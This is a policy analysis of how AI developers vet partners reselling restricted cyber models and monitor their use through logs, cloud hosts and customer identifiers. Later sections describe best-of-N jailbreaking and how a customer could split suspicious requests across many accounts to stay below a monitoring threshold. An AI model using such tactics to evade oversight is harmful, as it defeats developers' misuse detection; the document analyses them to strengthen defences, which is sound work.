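Customers outside the United States may have to wait longer for access. By May, the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access to its models, Croft reports in Cyber Daily. ENISA has since gained access to Mythos, according to Techzine, and OpenAI has given its cyber models to ENISA, to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and to Ukraine's digital ministry. Frontline Defenders started in the United States, with partner countries to follow. American public bodies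 also pay less, since OpenAI offers every verified government entity the Blue tier at half the commercial rate.

Waiting for access does less harm where countries use the same software. When MikroTik fixed its routers, owners in Kenya and Poland could install the update at the same time. A health ministry that wrote its own hospital records system doesn't get this benefit, because nobody with access to the models has a reason to examine that system. International partners such as Capgemini and NCC Group already work in many countries and could examine some of these systems if their contracts let them use the models there.

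Brussels is also trying to reduce the EU's dependence on American decisions (Euronews, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, July 2026). The Commission and ENISA plan a blueprint for secure access and a testing platform for organisations in energy, transport, health, finance and public administration, according to eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning*. These measures may shorten the wait for European hospitals, but they don't help poorer countries outside the EU, which have less bargaining power with developers.

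### Paid by volume

Partners earn money from the same activity they are supposed to police. A consultancy that turns away a suspicious client loses the fee at once, while the benefit goes to others whose networks the client might have attacked. The developer has a similar conflict of interest, because it usually charges by the amount of text its models process. NATO's use of up to 300 billion tokens a month (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write) is a large sales figure, but it does not show how much safer NATO's networks are.

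The usual reply is that partners have too much to lose. A security company whose staff helped someone break into a hospital could lose its access to the models, and many of its customers would leave. This is a good argument for a large, established firm, for which no single client is worth the risk, but it is weaker for a new firm that badly needs its first contracts. That difference gives OpenAI a respectable reason to prefer big vendors despite the effect on competition. The argument also depends on someone discovering the misuse. Partners could reduce the conflict of interest by having someone who earns no commission on the sale approve each penetration test.

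### What a delay of a few months is worth

Restricting a model delays attackers only until they can get something similar elsewhere. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, estimated this delay in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

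On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 matched models that were four months older. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. One long run of the simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open models.

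The estimate may not hold for the newest restricted models. AISI cautions that it does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed in April. In a later British and American test, Kimi K3, another open-weight model, was well behind the leading US models on offensive tasks but ahead of GLM-5.2. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping develop exploits.

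Suppose a partner finds an unknown flaw in a popular file-transfer program on the day a restricted model appears, and the program's maker needs six weeks to repair it. If attackers get a comparable model after four months, customers have about eleven weeks to install the fix. If attackers get one after seven months, customers have more than five months. The 45 per cent of providers in ENISA's survey that needed over three months would miss the shorter deadline, but at least some would meet the longer one.

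In practice the time is shorter at both ends. GPT-5.5 appeared in April, but OpenAI's partners could not use it for customers until late June, and many of their products arrived only in September. At the other end, once a fix is published, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed. CERT Polska brought its announcement forward because outsiders had reconstructed some of the MikroTik flaws from the updates. Attackers can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within days, sometimes hours, and they may not need a restricted model.

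The delay therefore gives defenders time to find flaws and prepare fixes in private, but very little time to install those fixes once they are public. An organisation that patches within days gets most of the benefit. One that patches every quarter may even be worse off for a while, because attackers can use each new fix to find a flaw that the organisation has not yet patched. Its best protection may be a partner that can block the attack at the firewall until the update is installed. For old equipment that no longer gets updates, the extra months help only if the owner uses them to replace it or take it off the internet.

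## What can vetting a partner establish?

A restricted model gives defenders extra months, but these do not help against an attacker whom the developer has approved as a partner. Vetting, the set of checks a developer makes before granting access, is meant to keep such attackers out. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the part of vetting that establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. They are based on banking practice. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) explains that anti-money-laundering rules require banks to screen each new customer and its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, and to refuse anyone on a blacklist.

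AI researchers have borrowed the idea. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests similar checks, including government-issued identity documents, for anyone who wants a model with dual-use capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, treats user verification as one of several access controls, alongside tiered access and staged release, in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025).

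Some applicants need more scrutiny than others. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would let people use low-risk learning tools anonymously and reserve the most capable systems for vetted organisations, with full records of identity and use. It warns against giving each more powerful model the same open access as the last, and against restricting harmless systems because of worries about dangerous ones. In a partner network, a consultancy that builds invoice assistants needs only a light check, but a firm that wants to use a Red model to break into clients' networks should have to answer all the questions in the table.

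| Question | Evidence available | How soon it goes stale | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the applicant who it says it is? | Company registration, tax number, identity documents of the person applying | As soon as the firm changes hands or the person leaves | Whether the firm does any real business |
| Who owns it? | Share registers, ownership filings, a signed declaration | At the next sale of shares; public filings may lag by months | Owners who use someone else's name, or who have influence without shares |
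| Is its purpose lawful? | Statement of intended use, professional accreditation, contracts, references | With each new client | What the firm will do once it has access |
| Can it keep credentials safe? | Security audits, login settings, staff checks | Audits describe a past period, and staff change constantly | Whether one employee will lend or lose a key |
| Will it check its own customers? | Written procedures, records of refusals, a trial application | With each new customer or sales target | Whether it will turn away a client who pays well |

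OpenAI requires signed legal statements for Daybreak access, in addition to its checks on identity and account security, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI does not list ownership checks or a partner's checks on its own customers among the controls there, though Persona's business check may include ownership.

### Identity

Checking a person's documents is cheap. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) cites a commercial service with prices starting at $2 per check, so a developer could check one person at each of 10,000 firms for about $20,000. Confirming that a company exists is cheap too, since most countries keep a register. But a criminal can register a company, and the entry does not show whether it has staff, clients or an office. A developer learns more from several years of accounts, or from calling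 the firm on a number the applicant did not supply. Even a long history is not conclusive, because people can buy old companies that have stopped trading.

Verifying an account is also less thorough than a full KYC check. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a more modest standard, under which a platform verifies each customer's identity, keeps records linking requests to that customer, and lets auditors or regulators inspect those records. An investigator could then find out which account sent a request, but would still have to work out who was behind the company and what they wanted.

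*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that identity checks deter misuse as well as keeping people out, because someone who loses access must pass the check again to return. This works best if the developer records the people behind a company as well as its name, since someone who has lost access can easily register a second company but will find it harder to recruit a second director who has a clean record and is willing to act for them.

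### Anthropic's ownership test

Ownership takes more work to establish, as Anthropic's experience suggests. The company already barred customers in China and certain other regions, but some gained access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. In September 2025 it extended the ban to organisations controlled by companies from those regions, wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) applies the ban to any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region.

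Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments can compel such companies to share data or help intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It also worries that these companies could use Claude's answers to train rival models. Daily Tribune (2025) carried a comment calling Anthropic's ban the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company. An executive acknowledged a negative effect on revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

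A great advantage of the test is that a reviewer can apply it without guessing at anyone's intentions, but working out the percentage can be difficult. Suppose the applicant is a software firm in Singapore. A holding company in the Cayman Islands owns 60 per cent of it, and a company in Shanghai owns 60 per cent of the holding company. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Shanghai company 36 per cent of the applicant, which passes. But the Shanghai company controls the holding company, which controls the applicant, so a reviewer who follows control would fail it. Anthropic's broader wording about control points towards refusal. The reviewer needs the holding company's share register to see the problem, however, and the applicant may be the only one who can provide it.

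A shareholder with 49 per cent and the right to appoint most of the directors falls below the threshold but still controls the firm. An owner can also put shares in the name of a friend or a lawyer. A firm may change hands the week after approval, so the contract needs to require it to report any change of ownership, and the developer needs to repeat the check from time to time.

Ownership is also a poor guide to conduct. Anthropic's rule excludes a harmless games studio in Berlin if a Chinese company owns most of it, but on its own the rule would admit a wholly American firm that breaks into networks for money. The rule addresses concerns about foreign governments, so a developer worried about ordinary crime has to look at what the applicant does.

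### Purpose

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes that developers ask applicants for a statement of intended use and review it, much as research institutions review plans for dual-use experiments. A penetration-testing firm could describe its usual clients, the kinds of systems it tests and how it confirms that their owners have agreed to the tests. The reviewer can then compare the statement with other evidence. Professional accreditation suggests that the firm has the necessary skills and has agreed to a code of conduct. Contracts and references suggest that it has real clients, although applicants tend to choose clients who will praise them. Past clients whom the reviewer finds independently will probably be franker.

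All of this evidence is about a partner's past, but the developer wants to know how the partner will behave in the future. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests how models respond to dangerous biology questions, recommends giving verified scientists access to some material that models should refuse to give others. It also acknowledges that intent is harder to verify than identity, and that users may share credentials or fake their origin. Intent is also hard to verify for a penetration testing firm, because its lawful work looks like crime. A record of honest tests shows that the firm can break into networks, but it doesn't guarantee that the firm will stay honest if it runs short of money.

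Requiring a signed statement does little to deter a determined liar, but it gives the developer clear grounds to end access if the firm doesn't do what it said, and it can help a prosecutor show that the firm lied.

### Credentials

Security audits are the usual evidence that a firm can protect its keys. In a SOC 2 Type II report, an independent accountant assesses whether a firm's controls worked over a past period, often six months or a year. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks in between. *Beyond Training* notes that Anthropic publishes both for its own systems, and a developer can ask its partners for the same.

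The reviewer should first check what the audit covered. A consultancy may hold a valid certificate that covers its payroll and client records but not the separate laboratory where its penetration testers work. A small firm may have no certificate because audits are expensive. In that case, the developer could check directly whether staff need a physical security key to log in, how many people can use the model, and how quickly the firm revokes access when someone leaves.

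Audits also reveal little about particular employees. For staff at AI laboratories, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes five levels of vetting, from baseline checks to interviews with the employee and referees, and a rule that critical operations need two people. It presents this combination as the strongest practical private substitute for government security clearance. Few partners could vet thousands of consultants this thoroughly, but they could apply some of these measures to the dozen who use a Red model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, takes a similar approach to outside access in general, with a matrix that relates the kind of access to the risks it creates.

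### The partner's own customers

A developer can require a partner to check its customers by using a flow-down term, a contract duty that the partner must in turn impose on its own customers or sub-resellers. This makes sense because the partner is closer to those customers, though no company in the chain has all the relevant information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them, while users know their own plans but may not know the weaknesses.

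Before approving a partner, the developer can ask who there has the authority to refuse a customer, read a sample of customer files and find out how many applicants the partner turned away last year. If it turned away none, it is more likely that nobody checked carefully than that every applicant was honest. The most revealing test is probably a trial application. The developer has someone pose as a new client who wants a penetration test on somebody else's network, and the partner passes if it asks for the network owner's written permission.

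Even this shows only how the partner behaved on one day with one client. The partner may act differently if a real criminal calls when the sales team has a quarterly target to meet.

### Ten bad firms among 10,000

Even good screening lets some bad applicants through when enough firms apply. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 firms apply for access to a model and ten of them plan to misuse it. The developer's screening catches 90 per cent of bad applicants and wrongly flags 2 per cent of good ones.

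| | Bad firms | Good firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 9 | about 200 | about 209 |
| Pass | 1 | about 9,790 | about 9,791 |

Only about 4 per cent of the flagged firms are bad, because good applicants heavily outnumber bad ones. If the developer rejects every flagged firm, it turns away 200 honest ones, some of which protect hospitals or water systems. A reviewer who spends a day on each flagged firm would need most of a working year.

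If ten bad firms apply and the screening has a 90 per cent chance of catching each one, on average one will pass. If the results are independent, the chance of catching all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one gets in. Raising the catch rate to 99 per cent lowers that chance to about 10 per cent, but a stricter screen usually flags more good firms as well.

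Giving flagged firms a second review is fairer to the good ones but lets more bad ones through. Suppose the reviewers clear every good firm and catch 90 per cent of the bad ones they see. They would then clear an average of 0.9 of the nine flagged bad firms, raising the expected number of bad firms with access from 1 to 1.9 and the chance of at least one to 88 per cent.

A rejected criminal can also apply again under another name. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of passing each time has a better than even chance of getting in within seven attempts. The ten bad firms' chances might not be independent either, since they might all pass if they bought their papers from the same skilled forger. The developer would also struggle to measure its catch rate, because it learns about the firms it missed only when someone discovers what they did.

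Screening still achieves a lot in this example, reducing the share of bad firms from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,800 approved firms. But the developer can lose this gain when approved firms give their customers access. Suppose 1,000 of the approved firms each give 20 customers direct access to the model without checking any of them. If bad customers are as common as bad applicants were, about 20 of these 20,000 customers are bad. Including the bad firm that passed screening, there are about 21 bad users. There would have been ten if the developer had approved all 10,000 applicants and forbidden resale.

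The true number could be higher, because criminals would soon learn which partners do no screening. If the partners screened as well as the developer, about two of the 20 would get through. If the partners limited customers to output-only access, none of the 20 could use the model directly, though some might misuse a report. By comparison, raising the developer's own catch rate from 90 to 95 per cent would keep out an average of 0.5 more bad firms. A developer with a small compliance team may therefore do more good by limiting what its partners pass on than by vetting the partners more closely.

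### Cobalt Strike and its pirated copies

Cobalt Strike is an older dual-use product whose maker vets the buyers. Penetration testers use it to imitate an intruder who has gained a foothold in a network and wants to spread. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that the tool dates from 2012 and that Fortra, a security software company, bought it in 2020. Criminals mostly avoided Fortra's vetting, however careful it was, by downloading pirated copies, often of older versions, from illegal marketplaces. They used these copies in real attacks, including ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays.

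In April 2023 Fortra joined Microsoft and Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among health organisations, in a legal and technical campaign against the copies. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes the campaign as larger and more complex than its earlier operations, which disrupted the systems criminals used to control a family of malware. This time the partners set out to remove illegal copies of a legitimate product. They identify a server running a copy, verify it, and send the hosting company a takedown notice. They have automated much of this process.

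The campaign against unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seems to have had good results. In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of these copies seen in use had fallen by 80 per cent in two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Number of Unauthorized Cobalt Strike Copies Plummets 80%*. The campaign also shut more than 200 malicious domains, according to ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow*. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) reports that the partners cut attackers' "dwell time" to less than a week in the United States, and attributes much of the improvement to faster takedown notices.

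These figures are Fortra's own and measure the number of copies. Headlines in The Record and ITPro present them as an 80 per cent fall in malicious use, which is a bigger claim. A criminal can attack many victims with one surviving copy, or switch to another tool after losing one. Fortra reported the decline as a percentage, so it is unclear how many copies remain. The campaign does suggest that enforcement after the sale can achieve something that vetting buyers could not, though it took three organisations years of work.

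Cobalt Strike differs from a hosted AI model in where it runs. It runs on the user's own computer, so a pirated copy keeps working whatever Fortra does to the original customer's licence. A hosted model runs on machines that belong to the developer or a cloud host. The user has only a key, which the developer can cancel within minutes without a hosting company's help. If someone stole a copy of the model itself, the developer would face much the same problem as Fortra does with pirated copies. Cancelling a key also doesn't remove exploits the model has already written, because the user has those as files.

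### AI chips sold through distributors

Advanced AI chips are a closer parallel in one way, because they reach customers through a chain of partners. Nvidia designs the chips, other companies build them into servers, and distributors sell the servers on. The United States requires a licence to export the most powerful chips to China, so sellers have to find out who will really use them. American prosecutors have recently charged several groups with deceiving sellers or the government about the real users.

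The largest case involves three people connected with Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that a company in Southeast Asia bought servers worth about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The company allegedly had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

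A visit to the customer should have exposed this, but the defendants allegedly arranged dummy servers in a warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. There were thousands of these replicas in all. Surveillance cameras later recorded two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers as they prepared some of the replicas for a government inspection.

The broker Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). The third defendant, a manager in the Taiwan office, is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

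If the allegations against Liaw are true, the customer had help from inside the manufacturer. He sat on its board and ran business development, and prosecutors say the defendants and the customer's executives prepared false papers to get the orders past the manufacturer's compliance team. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends that exporters file a standard form confirming they have screened the customer against official lists, verified its beneficial owner and resolved any warning signs. A compliance officer fooled by those papers could have signed such a form in good faith. An AI developer faces the same danger if the sales staff who want a partner approved also help the partner fill in its application.

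Other cases follow a similar pattern on a smaller scale:

- Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports charges in October 2026 over more than $300 million of servers, which allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false papers about the end user.
- A Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips under falsified shipping papers, according to realamericasvoice, in *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling*.
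- In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people over shipments that included at least 50 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, reports that the alleged front company was called Janford Realtor, an odd name for a buyer of AI hardware.

The November case also shows the limits of approving a distributor. According to Fortune (2025), the indictment describes one of the accused as the owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's chips, and his LinkedIn profile listed his company as a certified cloud partner. If the charge is true, a seller who relied on that status would have been wrong to trust him.

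### The order that failed

Vetting seems to have worked in another case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, an American claiming to act for a company in Thailand ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023. Six hundred of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China, and he signed a certificate that the servers were not going there. As a compliance review approached, he asked the seller to copy two associates into the emails. The seller noticed that one had a company in China, and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. The chip manufacturer then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The sale fell through, and so did a second attempt in 2024 to buy 500 servers in the name of a different Thai company. The charges against all three defendants have not yet been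 tested in court.

The certificate did nothing to stop this order. It helped that somebody read the emails carefully and that a company further up the chain made its own attempt to find the customer. An AI developer could do the same by contacting a sample of its partners' end customers directly. It would also be wise to finish the review before any money arrives, because a seller that has already received a large payment has a strong reason to accept the buyer's answers. In this case, the buyer had paid more than $20 million by the time the manufacturer looked into the order.

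CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports Nvidia's claim that the Thai case shows its checks work well. *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, drew the opposite lesson from the Super Micro charges a few days earlier. The two conclusions are compatible, because the would-be buyers in the Thai case gave themselves away in an email, while the Super Micro defendants allegedly had a warehouse, a logistics company and colleagues inside the seller. Document checks are much better at catching the first sort of applicant, who may well be more common. Neither case shows what share of diversions the checks catch, because prosecutions exclude undiscovered diversions.

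### What revocation changes

The strongest reason not to apply the chip cases directly to AI models is that a developer can revoke hosted access. A server that has reached a data centre in China will run for years. Nvidia told Maruccia's outlet that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products, but this only inconveniences a smuggler. A developer that discovers a bad partner can block further requests from the partner and from every customer who uses the partner's key. A vetting mistake therefore does less harm than it would for a chip exporter, provided that the developer finds out soon.

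In other respects, models are harder to control than chips. The Super Micro defendants allegedly needed false purchase records, freight and plain boxes to move $510 million of servers in a few weeks, and any of these might have attracted attention. A dishonest partner can share an access key in a single message. Smaller sales also leave less money for vetting. A chip exporter can afford to spend several days investigating a buyer before a $170 million order, but a security firm cannot do the same for a small business that pays it a few hundred dollars a month.

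The harm can also happen much faster. A smuggler needs many chips running for a long time to train a model, but a criminal may need a restricted cyber model for only an afternoon to write a working exploit. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal to give cyber defenders better AI access than attackers, therefore pairs identity checks with monitoring and limits on what each user can do. If the developer takes a week to notice a partner's misuse, the partner keeps every exploit it made that week.

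## What can a developer see after approving a partner?

A developer that runs its own model can log every request a partner sends, but it may not know which client each request is for. If the model runs on a cloud host, the developer may not see the requests. How soon it notices misuse therefore depends on who runs the model, who holds the account and what information the partner passes on.

### One request, from customer to model and back

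Suppose a ferry company hires a security firm to test whether an intruder could break into its booking site. The firm is an approved partner of the developer, which runs the model on its own machines. The ferry company's IT manager logs in to the firm's customer portal and requests the test. At this point only the partner can record what the manager asked for, which account they used, where they logged in from and what the contract allows.

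A consultant at the security firm then writes instructions for the model, adding some of the site's code and perhaps removing the ferry company's name for confidentiality. The partner can log the original request, the rewritten one and the consultant's identity. The developer receives only the rewritten request and can log that text, the partner's account and the network address of the partner's server, which might be in Dublin while the ferry company is in Greece.

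The model replies with a command meant to get past the booking site's login page. The developer can log the reply, and the developer's filters may block it. If they don't, the partner's software runs the command from the partner's own machines. The partner can record the target, the time and the result, and the booking site's logs may also show the attempt. The developer sees the result only if the software sends it back to the model to get a suggested next step. Even then, the developer can't tell from the site's address whether its owner agreed to the test.

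Finally, the partner sends its report to the ferry company and can log who downloads it. The developer can't see any of this stage, and neither company would know if an employee forwarded the report to a friend.

Who holds these records depends on the channel. In the table, "operator" means the company that runs the model, either the developer or a cloud host.

| Channel | Who can log the content | Account the operator sees | Location the operator sees | Who can log the actions |
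|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | The developer and the customer | The customer's | The customer's network | The customer |
| Cloud host | The host and the customer, sometimes the developer | The customer's account with the host | The customer's network | The customer, and the host for tools on its platform |
| Embedded product | The partner and the operator | The partner's | Usually the partner's servers | The partner, or the customer if the product runs on its machines |
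| Managed service | The partner and the operator | The partner's | Usually the partner's servers | The partner |

Misuse is probably easier to spot in an embedded product than in a managed service, although the two look alike in the table. Software that ranks security alerts sends thousands of similar requests, so a request for a working exploit stands out. The same request wouldn't stand out coming from a team of penetration testers, who ask for exploits all day.

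### What cloud hosts share with developers

Anthropic requires 30-day log retention for its most capable models on every platform. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule to all versions of Fable and Mythos released since June 2026. But Anthropic doesn't always receive the logs. The next table shows the companies' documented rules as of November 2026, except Microsoft's rules for OpenAI models, which date from May.

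| Platform and models | What the operator keeps | Who examines it | Does the developer receive the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platform: Fable, Mythos | All traffic, for at least 30 days | Anthropic's automated systems, and approved staff if flagged | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock: Fable | All traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS's automated systems, and AWS staff if flagged | No |
| Amazon Bedrock: OpenAI's closed models | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS's automated systems | No |
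| Google Cloud: Fable, Mythos, and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Google's and the developer's automated tools, and Google staff if flagged | Yes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5; for the others, the developer's tools can analyse the logs |
| Microsoft Foundry: OpenAI models | Suspicious samples set aside for human review | Microsoft's automated systems and staff | No |
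| Microsoft Foundry: Fable | All traffic, for at least 30 days | Anthropic's automated systems, and approved staff if flagged | Yes |

In June, customers who wanted Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS's *Data retention* now labels that setting "legacy". Amazon now does the review itself and shares no content with developers. A customer that forbids retention normally gets an error message when it tries to use Fable.

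OpenAI must approve each customer that wants its restricted Daybreak models on Bedrock, but under the European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps the flagged traffic to itself. Unless the Daybreak contracts provide for more, OpenAI has to rely on Amazon to notice what the approved customers do. In June, the standard edition still allowed Amazon to share the results of its automated checks with developers, though not the text. The November European edition doesn't mention such sharing.

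When Amazon suspects misuse, it emails the address on the account and may suspend access if nobody replies. If a partner holds the account for its clients, the partner gets the email. This works well when one client or one employee is responsible, but it gives a dishonest partner an early warning.

The arrangement on Google's platform is less clear. Google Cloud requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share their data with Anthropic, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* stated in July that retained data stayed in Google's cloud. Both may be true if Anthropic's tools examine the logs there. A partner that has promised its clients that nobody else will read their data should ask about this before signing.

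On Microsoft Foundry, what a developer can see depends on whose model the customer picks. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself and states that prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI. For Claude, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* states that "Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor", even when the hardware is in Microsoft's data centres. A security firm could therefore send the same client's code to an OpenAI model and to Claude through one Microsoft account, and Anthropic could see it but OpenAI could not.

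Customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team can also apply for reduced monitoring, although Microsoft may set stricter conditions for some advanced models. If Microsoft approves the application, it stops storing their content for human review, but its automated checks may continue.

### Keeping logs long enough to see a pattern

Developers want to keep logs because a single request can look innocent. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. A filter that checks each version separately and keeps no record may miss the attempt. Anthropic also points to espionage and extortion campaigns, which show up only across many requests, and to criminals who use a company's stolen keys.

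By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in cases such as an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log they cannot change. Anthropic deletes most of the text after 30 days. It keeps flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

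Many customers still object to the retention rule. Microsoft sells Fable 5 but reportedly restricted its own employees' use of it because of the rule, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*. Some customers also object to where their data is processed. When Claude became generally available on Foundry, customers could not restrict processing to Europe. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a big Dutch bank, had banned Anthropic's models on Foundry for this reason.

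Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers. The customer stores the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic promises that this requires no human review on its part. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

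This is a sensible design for a bank that worries about stolen keys or a rogue employee, because the bank wants to catch the culprit as much as Anthropic does. It is weaker if the organisation itself is misusing the model, since the flag goes to the people responsible for the misuse. Anthropic may still act on what its automated systems find, but only without its own staff reading the text. Before extending the system to partners, Anthropic should decide who receives a flag about a partner's client and what happens if the partner ignores it.

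While Anthropic rolls out the new system, eligible customers can use Fable with no retention. On Bedrock, this lasts until 31 December 2026. Filters still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can review those customers' past requests for patterns.

### One bad customer among 500

Even complete logs may not be enough to spot a suspicious customer if a partner sends all its customers' requests through one account. Suppose a partner has 500 customers who each send 200 ordinary requests in a month, and one of them also sends 400 suspicious requests. Those 400 are two thirds of that customer's 600 requests, but only about 0.4 per cent of the partner's 100,400. A developer that flags an account when 5 per cent of its requests look suspicious would miss this customer unless it could count each customer's requests separately.

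Filters also make mistakes, which helps to hide the customer. If the filter wrongly flags one ordinary request in 200, the partner's account produces about 500 false alarms in a normal month. The 400 suspicious requests raise the total to about 900. A careful analyst would notice the increase, but it could mean that the partner had won a large contract for penetration testing. If the flags were split by customer, almost every customer would have about one, and the customer sending the suspicious requests would have about 401.

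Developers can tell a partner's customers apart if the partner labels each request with a customer identifier, a fixed code for one customer or user. OpenAI calls it a safety identifier. The partner might send "user_7312" with every request from the same person and keep the list that links codes to names. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how one gateway passes these codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including when a cloud host runs the model. On Bedrock, the code could help Amazon tell a partner's customers apart, even though the developer never sees their requests.

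The identifier also lets a developer such as OpenAI block one offending user without cutting off the whole organisation. Without identifiers, OpenAI emails a warning to an organisation whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI ends the whole organisation's access to the model. In the invented case, 499 innocent customers would lose their service.

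OpenAI's general guidance recommends identifiers for products with individual users but does not require them. Its blocking rules currently concern suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. Daybreak partners' contracts may impose stricter duties for cyber work, but a developer that wants to trace a network attack would be unwise to leave identifiers optional.

Identifiers are only as reliable as the partner that assigns them. A blocked customer can return under a new name, so OpenAI tells businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The customer in the example could also open 40 accounts from the start and hide ten suspicious requests among 200 ordinary ones in each. Suspicious requests would then make up less than 5 per cent of each account's total, which would not trigger the alarm. A partner can group the 40 accounts together if it checks who owns each one, as it should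 before granting access, but it could also protect a bad client by giving it a new identifier every day.

Where the host keeps separate records for each customer resource, as Microsoft does for OpenAI models, a partner can set up one resource per client. This takes more administration than adding a code, but it also lets the partner cut off one client without affecting the others.

### Why partners resist identifiers

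Privacy is one reason, because a code without a name still links everything a person asks over months, and the requests themselves may reveal who they are. OpenAI suggests hashing the username or email address, which means using a formula to turn it into a string of characters. With a simple hash, someone who has a list of likely addresses can run them through the same formula and look for a match. A random code avoids this problem, though it may still count as personal data under European law because the partner can trace it back to someone.

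Partners also have commercial reasons not to share customer codes. The codes show the developer how many customers a partner has, how active each one is and which are growing. This is awkward if the developer also sells directly to the same companies. The worry seems reasonable. In April 2026, Microsoft told customers in its documentation for Claude in Foundry that it would share their contact details and usage volumes with the model's publisher, so that the publisher could contact them. A consultancy is unlikely to want the same arrangement for its own clients.

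Mistakes can also cost a partner money. According to OpenAI's guidance, the company cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a false alarm could permanently block the identifier of a client who was paying for legitimate tests. Partners also have some engineering work to do, because a product that uses several of OpenAI's interfaces must send the identifier through each one separately.

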